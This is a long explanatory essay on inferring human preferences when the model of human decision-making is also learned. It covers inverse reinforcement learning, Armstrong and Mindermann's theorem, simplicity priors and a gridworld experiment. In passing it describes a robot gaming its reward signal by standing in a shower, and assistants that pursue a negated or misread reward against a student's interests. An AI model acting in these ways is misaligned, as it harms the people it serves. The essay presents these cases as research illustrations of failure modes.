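# Inferring human preferences when the model of human decision-making is also learned

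## Why inferring what people want requires a model of how they decide

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from what they do. Economists infer preferences from job choices and car purchases, and roboticists infer them from recordings of human drivers. AI safety researchers study it because a machine that acts on someone's behalf has to find out what that person wants. But behaviour depends on both what a person wants and how they turn those wants into actions. People are often bad at the second part, so an observer can't assume that a person's actions directly show what they want.

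Suppose a student starts an essay two weeks early, works on it most evenings and hands it in a day late. The student may be a perfectionist who cared more about the essay than about the late penalty, and chose to submit it late to get one more evening of revision. Or the student may be an optimist who badly wanted to be on time but misjudged how long the last part would take. Both explanations fit the student's behavior, but a good assistant would help the perfectionist revise and tell the optimist to stop.

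### Policies, rewards and planners

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives this split a simple notation. An agent's *policy*, π, describes what the agent does in every situation. The *reward function*, R, represents what the agent wants by assigning a number to each state of the world or to each action in a state. The *planner*, p, maps a reward function to a policy, so that p(R) = π. The planner includes everything about how the person decides, such as skill, haste, forgetfulness and false beliefs. A planner and a reward function that together produce the observed policy are a *decomposition* of it. In the late essay example, the perfectionist and the optimist are two decompositions of the same behavior.

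In computer science, inferring a reward function from observed behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high reward. The inverse method can work well. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a Google Maps project that learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

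Such methods need a planner, and they usually take one off the shelf. The crudest choice is perfect optimality. A more forgiving choice, and the usual one, is *Boltzmann rationality*, under which a person in situation s picks action a with probability

P(a|s) ∝ exp(βQ(s,a)).

Here Q(s,a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in situation s, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and at large β the person almost always chooses the best action. If one of two options is better by 1 and β is 2, the person picks the worse one about 12 percent of the time, and a larger difference makes the mistake rarer. The formula treats mistakes as random noise, which is often reasonable but makes repeated mistakes very unlikely. If a student hands in ten essays late, and handing each one in late is worse by 1 than handing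 it in on time, the formula gives that a probability below one in a billion. A learner that uses the formula will instead infer that the student likes being late.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that economists and machine-learning researchers reached the same formula for choice probabilities from different explanations of why choices look random. In the economists' explanation, people always choose what is best for them, and their choices look random only because the observer can't see their passing tastes. In the machine-learning explanation, people really do randomise. No record of choices can show which explanation is right, so the formula alone can't tell us whether an odd choice was a mistake or reflected a hidden want.

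### What stays ambiguous when the planner is known

Suppose now that the learner somehow knows the planner. Some doubt about the reward function remains, of a fairly tame sort. The simplest case is rescaling. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a perfect optimiser behaves the same whether it counts its reward in dollars or in cents, and that a constant bonus in every state changes nothing either. The rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for four states describe the same incentives in different units. (Under Boltzmann rationality with a known β the scale does show up in behaviour, because larger stakes mean fewer slips. If β is unknown, doubling the rewards and halving β cancel out.)

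*Potential-based shaping* is less obvious. Assign any number Φ(s) to each situation s, and replace the reward function R by

R′(s,a) = R(s,a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next situation, E is the average over what that situation might be, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With hardly any discounting, this is like paying the student 5 for entering the library and charging 5 for leaving it. The payments cancel along any route. More exactly, the added terms sum to −Φ(s) over the whole future, whatever the person does from s onwards. Every action available in s therefore loses the same amount of value, and the Boltzmann formula, which depends only on differences in value between actions, gives the same probabilities as before. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that shaping and positive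 rescaling are the only changes guaranteed to preserve the best policy without further assumptions about the environment.

Rawat and Rust give an extreme example of how shaping can hide the true reward. They set the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This reward function fits the behaviour perfectly but only restates it, and it differs from the true reward only by a shaping term. Two reward functions that lead to the same behaviour in one environment can lead to different behaviour in another, so a car that learned a shaped version of drivers' preferences in a city may drive badly in the countryside.

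Observing the agent in more than one environment can reduce this ambiguity, because the shaping term contains an average over next situations. A shaping term that leaves behavior unchanged in one environment will usually change it in another where actions lead elsewhere. Rawat and Rust report a theorem by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) that two environments with sufficiently different dynamics are enough to determine the reward function up to a constant. Amin and Singh let the learner design the environments, and show that a small number of them, growing only logarithmically, is enough to recover everything about the reward function except its units and the constant. Their proof assumes that the agent behaves optimally in every environment.

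Economists often can't run such experiments, so they use an *anchor action*, meaning they assume they know the reward of one action in each situation. In a classic model of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine, whose cost the modeller sets. Kang calls this a normalisation and not a restriction, because the model can still represent any preferences over the remaining choices. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards, and possibly wrong predictions, even when the model fits the observed behaviour perfectly. Kang's description seems fair enough when the goal is to predict behaviour in an unchanged world, but Rawat and Rust's warning matters more when the goal is to learn what somebody actually wants.

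### What changes when the planner is unknown

All of these remedies depend on a known planner. People are not perfect optimisers. Rawat and Rust note that if the program AlphaZero beats every human at chess, then no human plays chess optimally. They also find relatively little work on adapting these methods to people who are not fully rational. Armstrong and Mindermann treat the resulting ambiguity as a separate and worse kind, because observing the person in many tasks may not remove it.

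The student example shows why. Let p be the chance that another evening of revision makes the essay late, and let k be the harshness of the late penalty, with k = 1 for an ordinary course. The perfectionist values the improvement from another evening at 3 and the ordinary penalty at 2, and judges the risk correctly, so this student keeps revising whenever 3 > 2kp, which means whenever kp < 1.5. The optimist values the improvement at only 1 and the ordinary penalty at 6, but always believes the risk is a ninth of its true size. This student keeps revising whenever 1 > 6kp/9, which is also whenever kp < 1.5.

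An experimenter can put both students through every available course, varying the penalty and the risk, and they will always behave the same way. At an ordinary penalty and a 90 percent risk, both keep revising, although the optimist would have stopped at once with a correct view of the odds. More environments narrow down the combination of planner and reward, but they cannot separate the two here because behaviour depends only on the combination.

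An observer might try to tell the optimist from the perfectionist by having a tutor announce that one more evening will certainly make the essay late. If the announcement corrects the optimist's error, the optimist compares 1 with 6 and stops, while the perfectionist compares 3 with 2 and carries on. But an optimist who discounts the warning by the same factor of nine also carries on. The test works for an observer who assumes that plain warnings correct this kind of mistake. That is probably true of many students, but it is still an assumption about the planner.

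Knowing the reward helps in the same way as knowing the planner. Rawat and Rust describe work by Anderson and colleagues on professional tennis players, where the reward is hardly in doubt because a server wants to win the game. With the reward fixed, the researchers could infer what servers believe about their serves, and they argued that distorted beliefs explain the servers' poor choices. In most of life, the reward is less clear. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that when both the reward and the planner are unknown, even complete knowledge of the policy and a preference for simple explanations do not single out the right decomposition.

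### Assistance games and the human model

So far the learner has only watched the human. In an *assistance game*, it also acts. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game between a human and a robot who receive the same reward. The reward function contains a parameter θ, which stands for what the human wants. At the start only the human observes θ, though both players know how likely each value of θ is. At each step, both players act, see each other's actions, collect their shared reward and move to the next state of the world. For example, a robot that sees someone make coffee every morning should learn that the person wants coffee and help them get it, rather than start wanting coffee itself.

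The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without anybody programming teaching or learning as goals. It doesn't tell the robot how to interpret what it sees. After each human action a in situation s, the robot updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

P(θ|a,s) ∝ P(a|s,θ) P(θ|s).

The factor P(a|s,θ) is the *human model*, the robot's account of how a person who wants θ would act. Inverse reinforcement learning traditionally assumes an expert who acts optimally, or a Boltzmann-rational "noisy" expert. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that acting like an expert is often not the best choice for the human. Someone who wants a robot to learn about coffee does better to show it where the spare beans are than to make one cup efficiently, and a robot that expects only efficient coffee-making will misinterpret the demonstration.

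Their game still makes strong assumptions about the human. Armstrong (2016), in *What does an imperfect agent want?*, objects that it assumes humans know their true reward function, which in his view they don't. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, relax the assumption that the human is rational. Cooperation doesn't remove the milder ambiguities either. According to *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a game played in a single environment leaves the reward function as underdetermined as before.

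A designer can write the human model in advance or let the robot learn it. With a written model, θ is the only unknown, so every human action is evidence about what the person wants. If the model is wrong, the robot can become confident of something false, as in the case of the ten late essays. A learned model adds a second unknown, ψ, for how the person decides, so the robot must judge pairs of θ and ψ. This protects it from the designer's errors about human psychology. But if two pairs predict the same actions, as with the perfectionist and the optimist, Bayes' rule never changes the odds between them, no matter how many actions the robot observes.

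### Brain-like AGI

The choice is especially pressing for "brain-like AGI", Steven Byrnes's term in *What's the problem & Why work on it now?* (2024) for a hypothetical future artificial general intelligence whose algorithms resemble the main ingredients of human intelligence. Programmers would write a fairly compact set of learning rules rather than copy a brain neuron by neuron. Running those rules would build a very large model of the world from experience, perhaps with trillions of adjustable parameters. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* adds that the system's desires would come from a reward function, which sits in a "slot" in the source code that programmers can fill as they like. On Byrnes's account, the human cortex does most of the learning and starts from scratch, while the hypothalamus and brainstem supply the built-in reward. Byrnes notes that some would reject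 this division, including evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, who think the cortex has innate structure for particular tasks.

Such a system would have to understand people, and it would learn that understanding as part of its world-model rather than get it from a programmer. A programmer can type the Boltzmann formula into the code, but applying it requires identifying what counts as a person, which options that person saw, and what the person valued. In a brain-like system, those concepts form, unlabeled, only after the code is running, and they keep changing as the system learns. Byrnes doubts that researchers could keep up by inspection, because even if they could decipher any single entry in the world-model, there would be millions, and repeatedly pausing the system to reread them would let less careful competitors get ahead. These arguments concern a machine that doesn't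 exist, and better tools for reading learned models would weaken them.

Training a world-model to predict what happens next won't fill the gap. The perfectionist and the optimist generate identical forecasts, so predictive training never penalises the system for picking the wrong one. The designer still controls the reward function and the training environment, and Byrnes looks to the reward function, in particular to something like human social instincts, for a way to make such a system care about people.

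Rawat and Rust conclude that nobody can recover a unique set of rewards and beliefs from behaviour without strong prior assumptions. A machine that settles on one reading of the late essay therefore relies on some assumption, which may come from the designer's code or from a quirk of the learning process that no one chose. To evaluate a method that claims to learn people's wants and their mistakes together, we need to know which assumption separates the two and where it came from.

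## The theorem that behaviour does not determine preferences, even with a preference for simplicity

The perfectionist and the optimist behave alike because their numbers cancel out. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that coincidences like this are always possible, since for any policy and any reward function, however badly matched, some planner produces that policy from that reward function.

The proofs assume that the learner knows the environment and the person's policy perfectly, so observing more behaviour can't help. The only remaining task is to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

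### Every reward function fits every policy

Any policy π is compatible with any reward function R. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function, so that p(R) = π. This planner describes someone whose wants have no effect on their actions, which is absurd as psychology, but no behaviour contradicts it. The policy constrains the planner almost as little, ruling out only planners that do not produce π for any reward function.

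A small example shows how little the learner finds out. Suppose the student can either revise the essay or hand it in on each of two evenings, an ordinary one and the evening of the deadline. A policy picks one action for each evening, so there are 4 policies. A reward function assigns +1 or −1 to each action on each evening. That takes four values, so there are 2⁴ = 16 reward functions. A planner assigns one of the 4 policies to each of the 16 reward functions, so there are 4¹⁶ planners, about 4.3 billion.

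The observer now learns that the student revises on both evenings. For any given reward function, a compatible planner must map that reward function to this policy but can map the other 15 to any policy. That leaves 4¹⁵ planners, about 1.1 billion, for each of the 16 reward functions, including the one that makes revising the worse choice on both evenings. If the observer initially treated all planners as equally likely, the observed policy had a probability of 4¹⁵/4¹⁶, or one quarter, under every reward function. By Bayes' rule, an observer who started with all 16 reward functions equally likely still considers them equally likely. The observation excludes the 3¹⁶ planners that never produce this policy, about 1 percent of the total, but it excludes no reward function.

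Suppose the observer instead assumes that the student always takes the action with the higher immediate reward, and may do either when the two are equal. This leaves nine of the 16 reward functions, those under which revising isn't the worse action on either evening. An observer who assumes that the student always takes the action with the *lower* reward is also left with nine. The two lists share only four reward functions, those under which the two actions have equal rewards on each evening. Both observers saw the same behaviour, so their lists differ only because of their assumptions.

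Most of the 4.3 billion planners are gibberish, and a sensible observer wouldn't treat them all as equally likely. That is a fair complaint about the count, but it doesn't say which planners deserve more weight. The probability that someone with reward function R would follow policy π is

P(π|R) = Σₚ P(π|R,p) P(p),

and nobody can calculate it without a prior P(p) over planners. Nor does the ambiguity need absurd planners. The perfectionist and the optimist are both believable students, and *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) describes a similar pair, a biased user in one environment and an unbiased user in a rescaled one, whom a passive observer can't tell apart. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the result to David Hume's argument that no set of facts about what is can establish what ought to be without some further premise.

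### What a wrong guess can cost

An assistant might accept that it can't learn what the student wants, and look for a policy that does tolerably well in every case. The usual measure of failure is *regret*, the value lost by following a policy π instead of the best one for the reward function R:

Reg(π,R) = V*(R) − V(π,R).

V(π,R) is the expected total reward of policy π under R, and V*(R) is the highest expected total reward of any policy. Armstrong and Mindermann take a bound from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies robots whose reward signal may be false. One of its examples is a household robot that gets high reward readings by standing in the shower. If any reading might be false, the robot can't tell whether to trust those readings and stay in the shower or to go and bake cakes.

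The bound comes from pairing a reward function with its opposite. Let R be the reward function with the largest gap between the value of its best policy, M, and the value of its worst, m. The largest possible regret is then M − m. If the assistant follows a policy with value g under R, its regret is M − g when R is the true reward function. If the true reward function is −R, every value changes sign, so the assistant gets −g when it could have had −m, and its regret is g − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so whichever policy the assistant follows, at least one of them is half of M − m or more.

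In the student's case, suppose the assistant acts once each evening. The total reward lies between −2 and 2, so the worst possible regret is 4. An assistant that revises both times, as the student does, has a regret of 4 if the student wanted to hand in the essay both times. An assistant that tosses a coin each evening never has an expected regret above 2, which is the best guarantee available. An assistant judged only by its worst case would therefore do better to ignore the student and toss coins.

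This is a worst-case bound, and it applies only if −R remains plausible. An assistant with good reason to think −R very unlikely need not choose at random. Everitt and colleagues find their result unsurprising, since a signal that may be false in any way has no real connection with the truth. Their next theorem is more worrying because its assumptions are milder. Suppose a robot faces ten states whose readings might be false and knows that at most two of them are. In some problems, a robot that treats its readings only as evidence about the true reward still gets just a tenth of the reward it could, for almost any initial beliefs. Assuming that most of the evidence is accurate is therefore not enough, and the robot also needs some way to tell which part is false.

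### Three decompositions that explain nothing

Many decompositions are compatible with the same behaviour, so a learner needs a rule for choosing between them, usually simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three *degenerate decompositions*, which fit all behaviour but give no credible account of what the person wants.

The *indifferent* decomposition, (p_π, 0), combines the planner that always returns π with a reward function that is zero everywhere. It implies that the student hands essays in late but has no preferences. An assistant that accepted this would have no reason to help the student.

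The *greedy* decomposition is (p_g, R_π). The reward function R_π gives 1 to the action the student takes in each situation and 0 to every other action, and the greedy planner p_g takes the action with the highest immediate reward. R_π is similar to, but cruder than, the reward function that Rawat and Rust build from the logarithm of choice probabilities. Under this decomposition, the student wants to do exactly what they do, including handing in essays late. An assistant that accepted it would help the student to be late again.

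The *negated* decomposition, (−p_g, −R_π), reverses the sign of both the planner and the reward. Under this decomposition, the student hates what they do, and their planner always picks the action they hate most. An assistant that believed this would try to prevent whatever the student was about to do.

None of the three decompositions includes anything like an ordinary human bias. The student never makes a mistake under the indifferent and greedy decompositions, and makes one at every step under the negated decomposition.

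### Why a preference for simplicity does not exclude them

*Kolmogorov complexity* gives "simple" an exact meaning. For a programming language L, the complexity K_L(x) of an object x is the length, in bits, of the shortest program in L that outputs a description of x. A million nines have low complexity because a short loop prints them, whereas a million rolls of a ten-sided die almost certainly require a program not much shorter than the list of rolls. A learner can turn this measure into a prior by giving each explanation a weight of 2^−K, so each extra bit halves the weight.

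Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program for the simplest decomposition (p, R) that fits the student's behaviour. With an added instruction that applies p to R, this program produces the policy π. A few more lines can wrap π in a planner that ignores its input and add a zero reward function, which gives the indifferent decomposition. Alternatively, a few lines can define a reward of 1 for matching π and 0 for anything else, and add a loop that searches for the highest reward. This gives the greedy decomposition, and adding two minus signs to it gives the negated one.

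Each of these additions is a fixed piece of code that doesn't depend on the student. If the longest has c bits, all three degenerate decompositions have at most K + c bits. No compatible decomposition has fewer than K bits, so all three are within c bits of the minimum. Nobody knows K or c for a real person, but if K were 10 million and c were 500, the difference would be at most 0.005 percent. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language "c-reasonable" if it can express these operations in at most c extra bits, and all of them are easy to write in ordinary programming languages.

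The sensible decomposition can also be negated without changing the behaviour it predicts. Define the planner −p by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so (−p, −R) fits the behaviour whenever (p, R) does. If (p, R) describes a student who wants a good mark and plans imperfectly, (−p, −R) describes a student who wants a bad mark and plans so perversely that they work hard. The two descriptions have almost the same length, and it isn't obvious which is shorter, because programmers minimise losses as often as they maximise rewards. But an assistant that learned −R and pursued it competently would do the student as much harm as it could.

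Armstrong and Mindermann consider penalising explanations for running time as well as length, by adding either the running time or its logarithm to the program length. Neither penalty puts the indifferent decomposition at a disadvantage, because its planner can contain any fast program that generates the student's behaviour and run it once. The greedy decomposition looks more vulnerable, because a planner that compares a thousand actions by computing R_π for each must run the whole policy a thousand times. With the logarithm, a thousandfold slowdown adds only about 10 bits. They also sketch a way to avoid the slowdown. If the planner can read the reward function's source code, it can recognise the pattern "1 for matching π", skip the search and run π once.

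Other repairs fail for similar reasons. Penalising only the reward function's complexity favours the indifferent decomposition, whose reward function is zero, while penalising only the planner's complexity favours the greedy one. Requiring both parts to be about equally complex excludes all three, but a learner could then treat the student as indifferent on weekdays and greedy at weekends, and adjust the split to meet that requirement.

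In the discussion under a repost of Armstrong's argument, a commenter proposed testing reward functions against obvious cases. The commenter had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich, so any reward function that ranked self-stabbing above the sandwich must be wrong and could be discarded. More examples would rule out more functions. Armstrong replied that a few such tests remove the reward functions they target but leave countless others, and that adding enough tests amounts to writing the right reward function by hand. That seems too pessimistic, since an assistant doesn't need the exact reward function and a large collection of tests might leave only tolerable ones. But every test relies on a judgement about what the person wanted, such as not being stabbed, and the tester has to supply that judgement because the record of the person's behaviour doesn't contain it.

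Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of judgement a *normative assumption*. It is an assumption about which wants are likely or what counts as a mistake, and behaviour alone can't supply it. They point out that people constantly judge each other's wants and lapses, and often agree, so people must share some of these assumptions.

Weak assumptions can reveal very little about a person's preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an observer who assumes only that the person is learning and will eventually do about as well as the best fixed way of acting. In general, this observer can work out the person's favourite action in each situation, but not how the person ranks the others. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can bound the error in the whole reward function, and the bound depends on how often the person visits each situation. In *Supervised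 Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) accept the theorem and instead train on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards. This works only if someone knows the rewards in those examples and the people the system meets later turn wants into actions in the same way as the people in the examples.

### What remains a conjecture

This does not yet show that a learner who prefers simple explanations would choose a degenerate one. A gap of 500 bits is tiny next to 10 million, but with weights of 2^−K it makes the longer explanation 2⁵⁰⁰ times less likely. If the sensible decomposition were the simplest, the learner could find it and give the indifferent and greedy ones almost no weight. Of the other decompositions described so far, only its negation, which differs by a couple of minus signs, would keep significant weight.

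Armstrong and Mindermann therefore need a further claim, that the sensible decomposition is well above the minimum complexity. They state this as Conjecture 9 and argue for it informally, because anyone who could formally define "sensible" would probably have solved the problem. One of their arguments concerns the anchoring bias, in which an irrelevant number affects a decision. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible decomposition has to include the size of this effect for each person and each product, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that judgements of rationality vary between and within cultures, and that thinkers have long failed to find a simple rule for inferring preferences from behaviour.

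The anchoring argument proves less than it seems to, because what people pay after seeing each number is part of their behaviour, so the policy is complex as well. The conjecture requires the decomposition to contain something that the policy lacks. In one sense it does, because it classes paying more after a high number as a mistake and paying more for better chocolate as a preference, and a list of payments doesn't include that distinction. But we can learn more from a decomposition than from the policy even if the decomposition doesn't need a longer program. For example, the shortest way to generate a chess program's moves is probably its search routine together with its method of scoring positions, and anyone who found that description would have found a planner and something close to a reward function. If brains work at all like this, the shortest program for a person's behaviour may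 contain the sensible decomposition. The long failure to find a simple rule is some evidence against this possibility, but people have also failed to find the shortest program for human behaviour.

The same construction would also show that simplicity can't guide physics, a conclusion few people accept. In this version, the laws of nature take the place of the planner, and the initial state of the universe takes the place of the reward function. An initially empty universe, plus a law that lists every event in history, fits all the evidence and is barely longer than the simplest alternative.

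The comparison weakens the case for the conjecture, but an assistant uses what it learns differently from a physicist. Physicists mostly use the laws and the initial state together, so two minus signs that cancel don't affect their predictions. When they want to know what would have happened from a different initial state, they can often set up that state in a laboratory and observe the result. An assistant takes the reward function out of its decomposition and pursues it with a better planner, so the minus signs no longer cancel. Nobody can give a student different wants and observe how the same planner pursues them, either.

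The conjecture is plausible but unproven, and the result about (−p, −R) doesn't depend on it. Both concern an idealised learner, since no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Real systems use cruder preferences for simplicity, such as penalties on large parameters to stop a network from memorising its data. Rohin Shah, who introduced the repost of Armstrong's argument, notes that the proof doesn't clearly apply to such methods and takes it only as suggesting that they would fail too.

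### Choosing a favourable programming language

Program length depends on the programming language, so a designer could also avoid the theorem's conclusion by choosing a suitable language. For example, the single digit 0 could stand for the sensible decomposition of this student, while every other decomposition takes a billion bits to write. Occam's razor would then select the sensible decomposition. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and so limit their claims to "reasonable" languages, though nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

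Changing the programming language could easily change which explanation of the student wins, even though it would barely change how complex the student is. The choice of language is usually defended as unimportant because a program written in one general-purpose language will run in another if a translator comes first, so the complexity of anything differs between the two languages by at most the length of a translator. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, quote Andrei Kolmogorov's guess that reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. That difference is negligible when measuring the complexity of *War and Peace*, but it can decide between two decompositions of nearly equal length, because a shift of 100 bits changes the odds between them by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

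Nobody has found a neutral language either. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* tried to derive one by letting universal computers emulate each other at random. Unnatural computers should be hard to emulate, so they should appear rarely in the long run and receive little weight. Müller proves that the process never settles into stable weights for the set of all computers, and thinks the reason it fails suggests that every other attempt must fail too. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a proof by Leike and Hutter that any policy in any environment can count as optimal for an idealised simplicity-based learner, given a suitable choice of universal computer. According to Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a basic lesson of machine learning is that every learning algorithm needs restrictive assumptions, which help in some circumstances and lead to failure in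 others.

A designer therefore has to choose, and building a brain-like system might be a good way to do so. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) treats a learner's existing knowledge as part of the machine used to measure simplicity. A brain-like AGI would have its own reward function and planner. If its planner resembled a human one, it could describe a student as "a planner like mine with different rewards". That description is short because the AGI already has the planner, whereas a reversed planner would need extra code. In such a language, the sensible decomposition could well be the simplest, and clearly simpler than its negation.

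Armstrong and Mindermann's proof would still hold. A language that shortens the description of the student's planner also shortens the description of the student's policy, and therefore those of the indifferent and greedy decompositions, so these stay within c bits of the minimum. But the sensible decomposition could now be the simplest, and if decompositions are weighted by 2^−K, being 30 bits simpler than another would make it about a billion times as probable.

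This is speculation about a system that nobody has built, and it depends on the machine planning roughly as people do. A machine that plans much better than the student would be wrong to assume that the student plans as it does. It would infer that a student who hands in ten essays late probably wanted to, and so mistake the effects of optimism for preferences. The architecture would supply the normative assumption that other people decide as the learner does, which is accurate only to the extent that they do.

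### Two algorithms for Alice

The theorem assumes that the learner's only evidence is the policy. Agents with the same policy can run on different programs, so an observer who can read an agent's program has more evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker.

Alice holds two kings, and the five shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king, so she has a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is one of the 990 pairs of cards he could have, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice decides to call, which means staying in and comparing cards, rather than fold and give up the hand.

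Alice may want the money, or she may want Bob and hope to put him in a good mood by letting him win big. Her call fits both reward functions, even though they are exact opposites in this hand. One possible program for Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Another estimates that chance from Bob's manner and calls if it is *below* one half. The action is the same, but anyone who can read the code can see that Alice expects to win and wants the money under the first program, and expects to lose and wants Bob under the second.

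Armstrong says in *Figuring out what Alice wants* that we could learn what a human Alice wants by watching her on other occasions, for instance when she glimpses Bob's cards or confides in a friend, but only because we already assume that she resembles other people. The theorem shows that a possible agent could want Bob and still behave as if it wanted money on every occasion, even when confiding in a friend. We dismiss that agent because it isn't like any human we know, which is a normative assumption.

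Reading the code also requires assumptions, because a programmer can give a variable any name. *Figuring out what Alice wants part II* examines a program that mixes two numbers, one calculated from the cards and the other from Bob's behaviour. The card number is easy to interpret, since it rises as Alice's hand improves against a random opponent. The behaviour number is harder to interpret because it might measure how strong Bob's hand is, or Alice might think that he bluffs and take the same confident manner as a sign of a weak hand. In that case, a fold that looked like an attempt to save money would be an attempt to lose to him. The variable's label would be easier to trust if the program corrected this number in the right direction whenever Bob showed his cards. A brain has no labels, so a learner must also work out what its parts represent.

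For some agents, even complete and well-labelled code isn't enough to determine their preferences. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* (2017) describes a machine whose entire program is to press button 0 until somebody outside presses a switch, then press button 1, and change back at the next press of the switch. The machine may want to press button 0 and the switch overrides it, or it may want to press button 1 and the switch lets it, or the switch may change what it wants. No part of the program marks one outcome as better than another, so the code can't show which interpretation is right.

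People do seem to have such parts. In the discussion under *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong proposes looking for the models of situations that a person forms and the labels of better or worse that the person attaches to them, and assuming that these labels reveal what the person wants. Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong elsewhere whether a perfect model of a human brain would help, and guessed that it wouldn't without a function that extracts beliefs, preferences and biases from it. A commenter who thought Armstrong's approach the most promising one available raised the related difficulty of deciding whose labels they are. When Bob wonders what Alice wants, his brain contains a model of her with her likes and dislikes attached, and a careless reader of his brain would mistake her desire to win his money for his own.

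## A neural network that learned planner and reward together

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns an idealised learner, so it doesn't settle what an ordinary neural network would do when learning the planner and reward function together. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this with simulated people in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. In their motivating example, which resembles the late essay, a graduate student misses a deadline. An assistant built to assume the wrong human bias might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again. Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so the researchers tried to train a network to learn them from behaviour.

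### The gridworlds and the simulated people

Each task was a randomly generated 14-by-14 grid with walls and seven squares that carried a positive or negative reward. A simulated person, or *demonstrator*, could step in four directions or stay put, and any step might slip sideways. The learner received 8,000 demonstrations, each a full policy for one grid. It also received each grid's wall layout, but had to infer the rewards.

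There were six kinds of demonstrator, one of which planned optimally. Two were hyperbolic discounters, who overvalue nearby rewards. The naive one set out for a large reward but gave in to a smaller one on the way, while the sophisticated one foresaw the temptation and took a longer, more dangerous route to avoid it. A myopic demonstrator never noticed distant rewards. An overconfident one underestimated the risk of slipping and walked close to harmful squares, and an underconfident one made wide detours around them. Each kind also had a noisy version that chose actions by the Boltzmann formula, for a total of twelve demonstrators.

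The learned planner was a *value iteration network*. Ordinary value iteration gives each square a value equal to its own reward plus the value of the best next square, and repeats this over the whole grid until the values settle. Each repetition carries information about a reward one step further. The network's layers copy this structure, but the network learns the numbers that describe where moves lead, so training can turn a correct calculation into a biased one. Training uses gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments that each improve the fit, and it can adjust the guessed rewards in the same way as the planner.

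The network made only ten repetitions, but walking from one corner of the grid to the opposite corner takes at least 26 steps, so its planning was approximate even at its best.

To score an inferred reward function, the researchers planned optimally with it and measured how much true reward the resulting policy earned, as a percentage of the maximum. A random guess would earn about zero on average. Rohin Shah explained in a 2020 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, that the score depended mostly on finding the single best square. A learner could therefore score well while misjudging much of what the demonstrator wanted.

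### Three assumptions and two algorithms

Shah and colleagues assumed throughout that a demonstrator plans in the same way in similar tasks, so they used one network for all the grids. Sharing a planner helps rule out the indifferent decomposition, in which the planner ignores rewards. Such a planner would have to memorise thousands of separate routes, because the walls alone don't show where the demonstrator is heading. But a single planner could in principle contain a separate instruction for every grid, and Shah told AXRP that this was why he couldn't state the assumption formally. It relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions. It is also a strong assumption about people, since someone who plans a drive sensibly may plan an essay badly.

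Sharing a planner across grids doesn't rule out the negated pair, because its reversed planner can also be the same in every grid and predicts every move just as well. The researchers therefore needed another assumption, and they tried two.

One assumption was that the rewards are known in some tasks. The algorithm held the rewards fixed in 7,000 grids and trained the planner to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour. It then froze the planner and inferred the rewards in the other 1,000. This training rules out a reversed planner, which would move away from squares known to be good.

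The other assumption was that the demonstrator is close to optimal. Before using any demonstrations, the researchers simulated 7,000 policies of an optimal agent and trained the planner network to imitate them. They then froze the planner and fitted rewards to the real demonstrations. Finally, they used gradient descent to adjust the planner and the rewards together.

For comparison, they trained the same network to imitate either an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational agent, then froze it and used it to infer rewards. They also tried joint training without the optimal start, and an exact planner in place of the network. The table gives average scores, along with separate averages for the noise-free and noisy demonstrators, calculated from the individual results.

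| How the learner got its planner | All twelve | Six without noise | Six with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming optimality | 67.0 | 87 | 47 |
| Network, assuming Boltzmann rationality | 79.7 | 75 | 85 |
| Network, trained on known rewards | 89.5 | 87 | 92 |
| Joint training from an optimal start | 86.4 | 87 | 86 |
| Joint training without that start | 2.6 | 3 | 3 |
| Exact planner, assuming near-optimality | 71.9 | 96 | 48 |

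### The starting weights as an assumption about people

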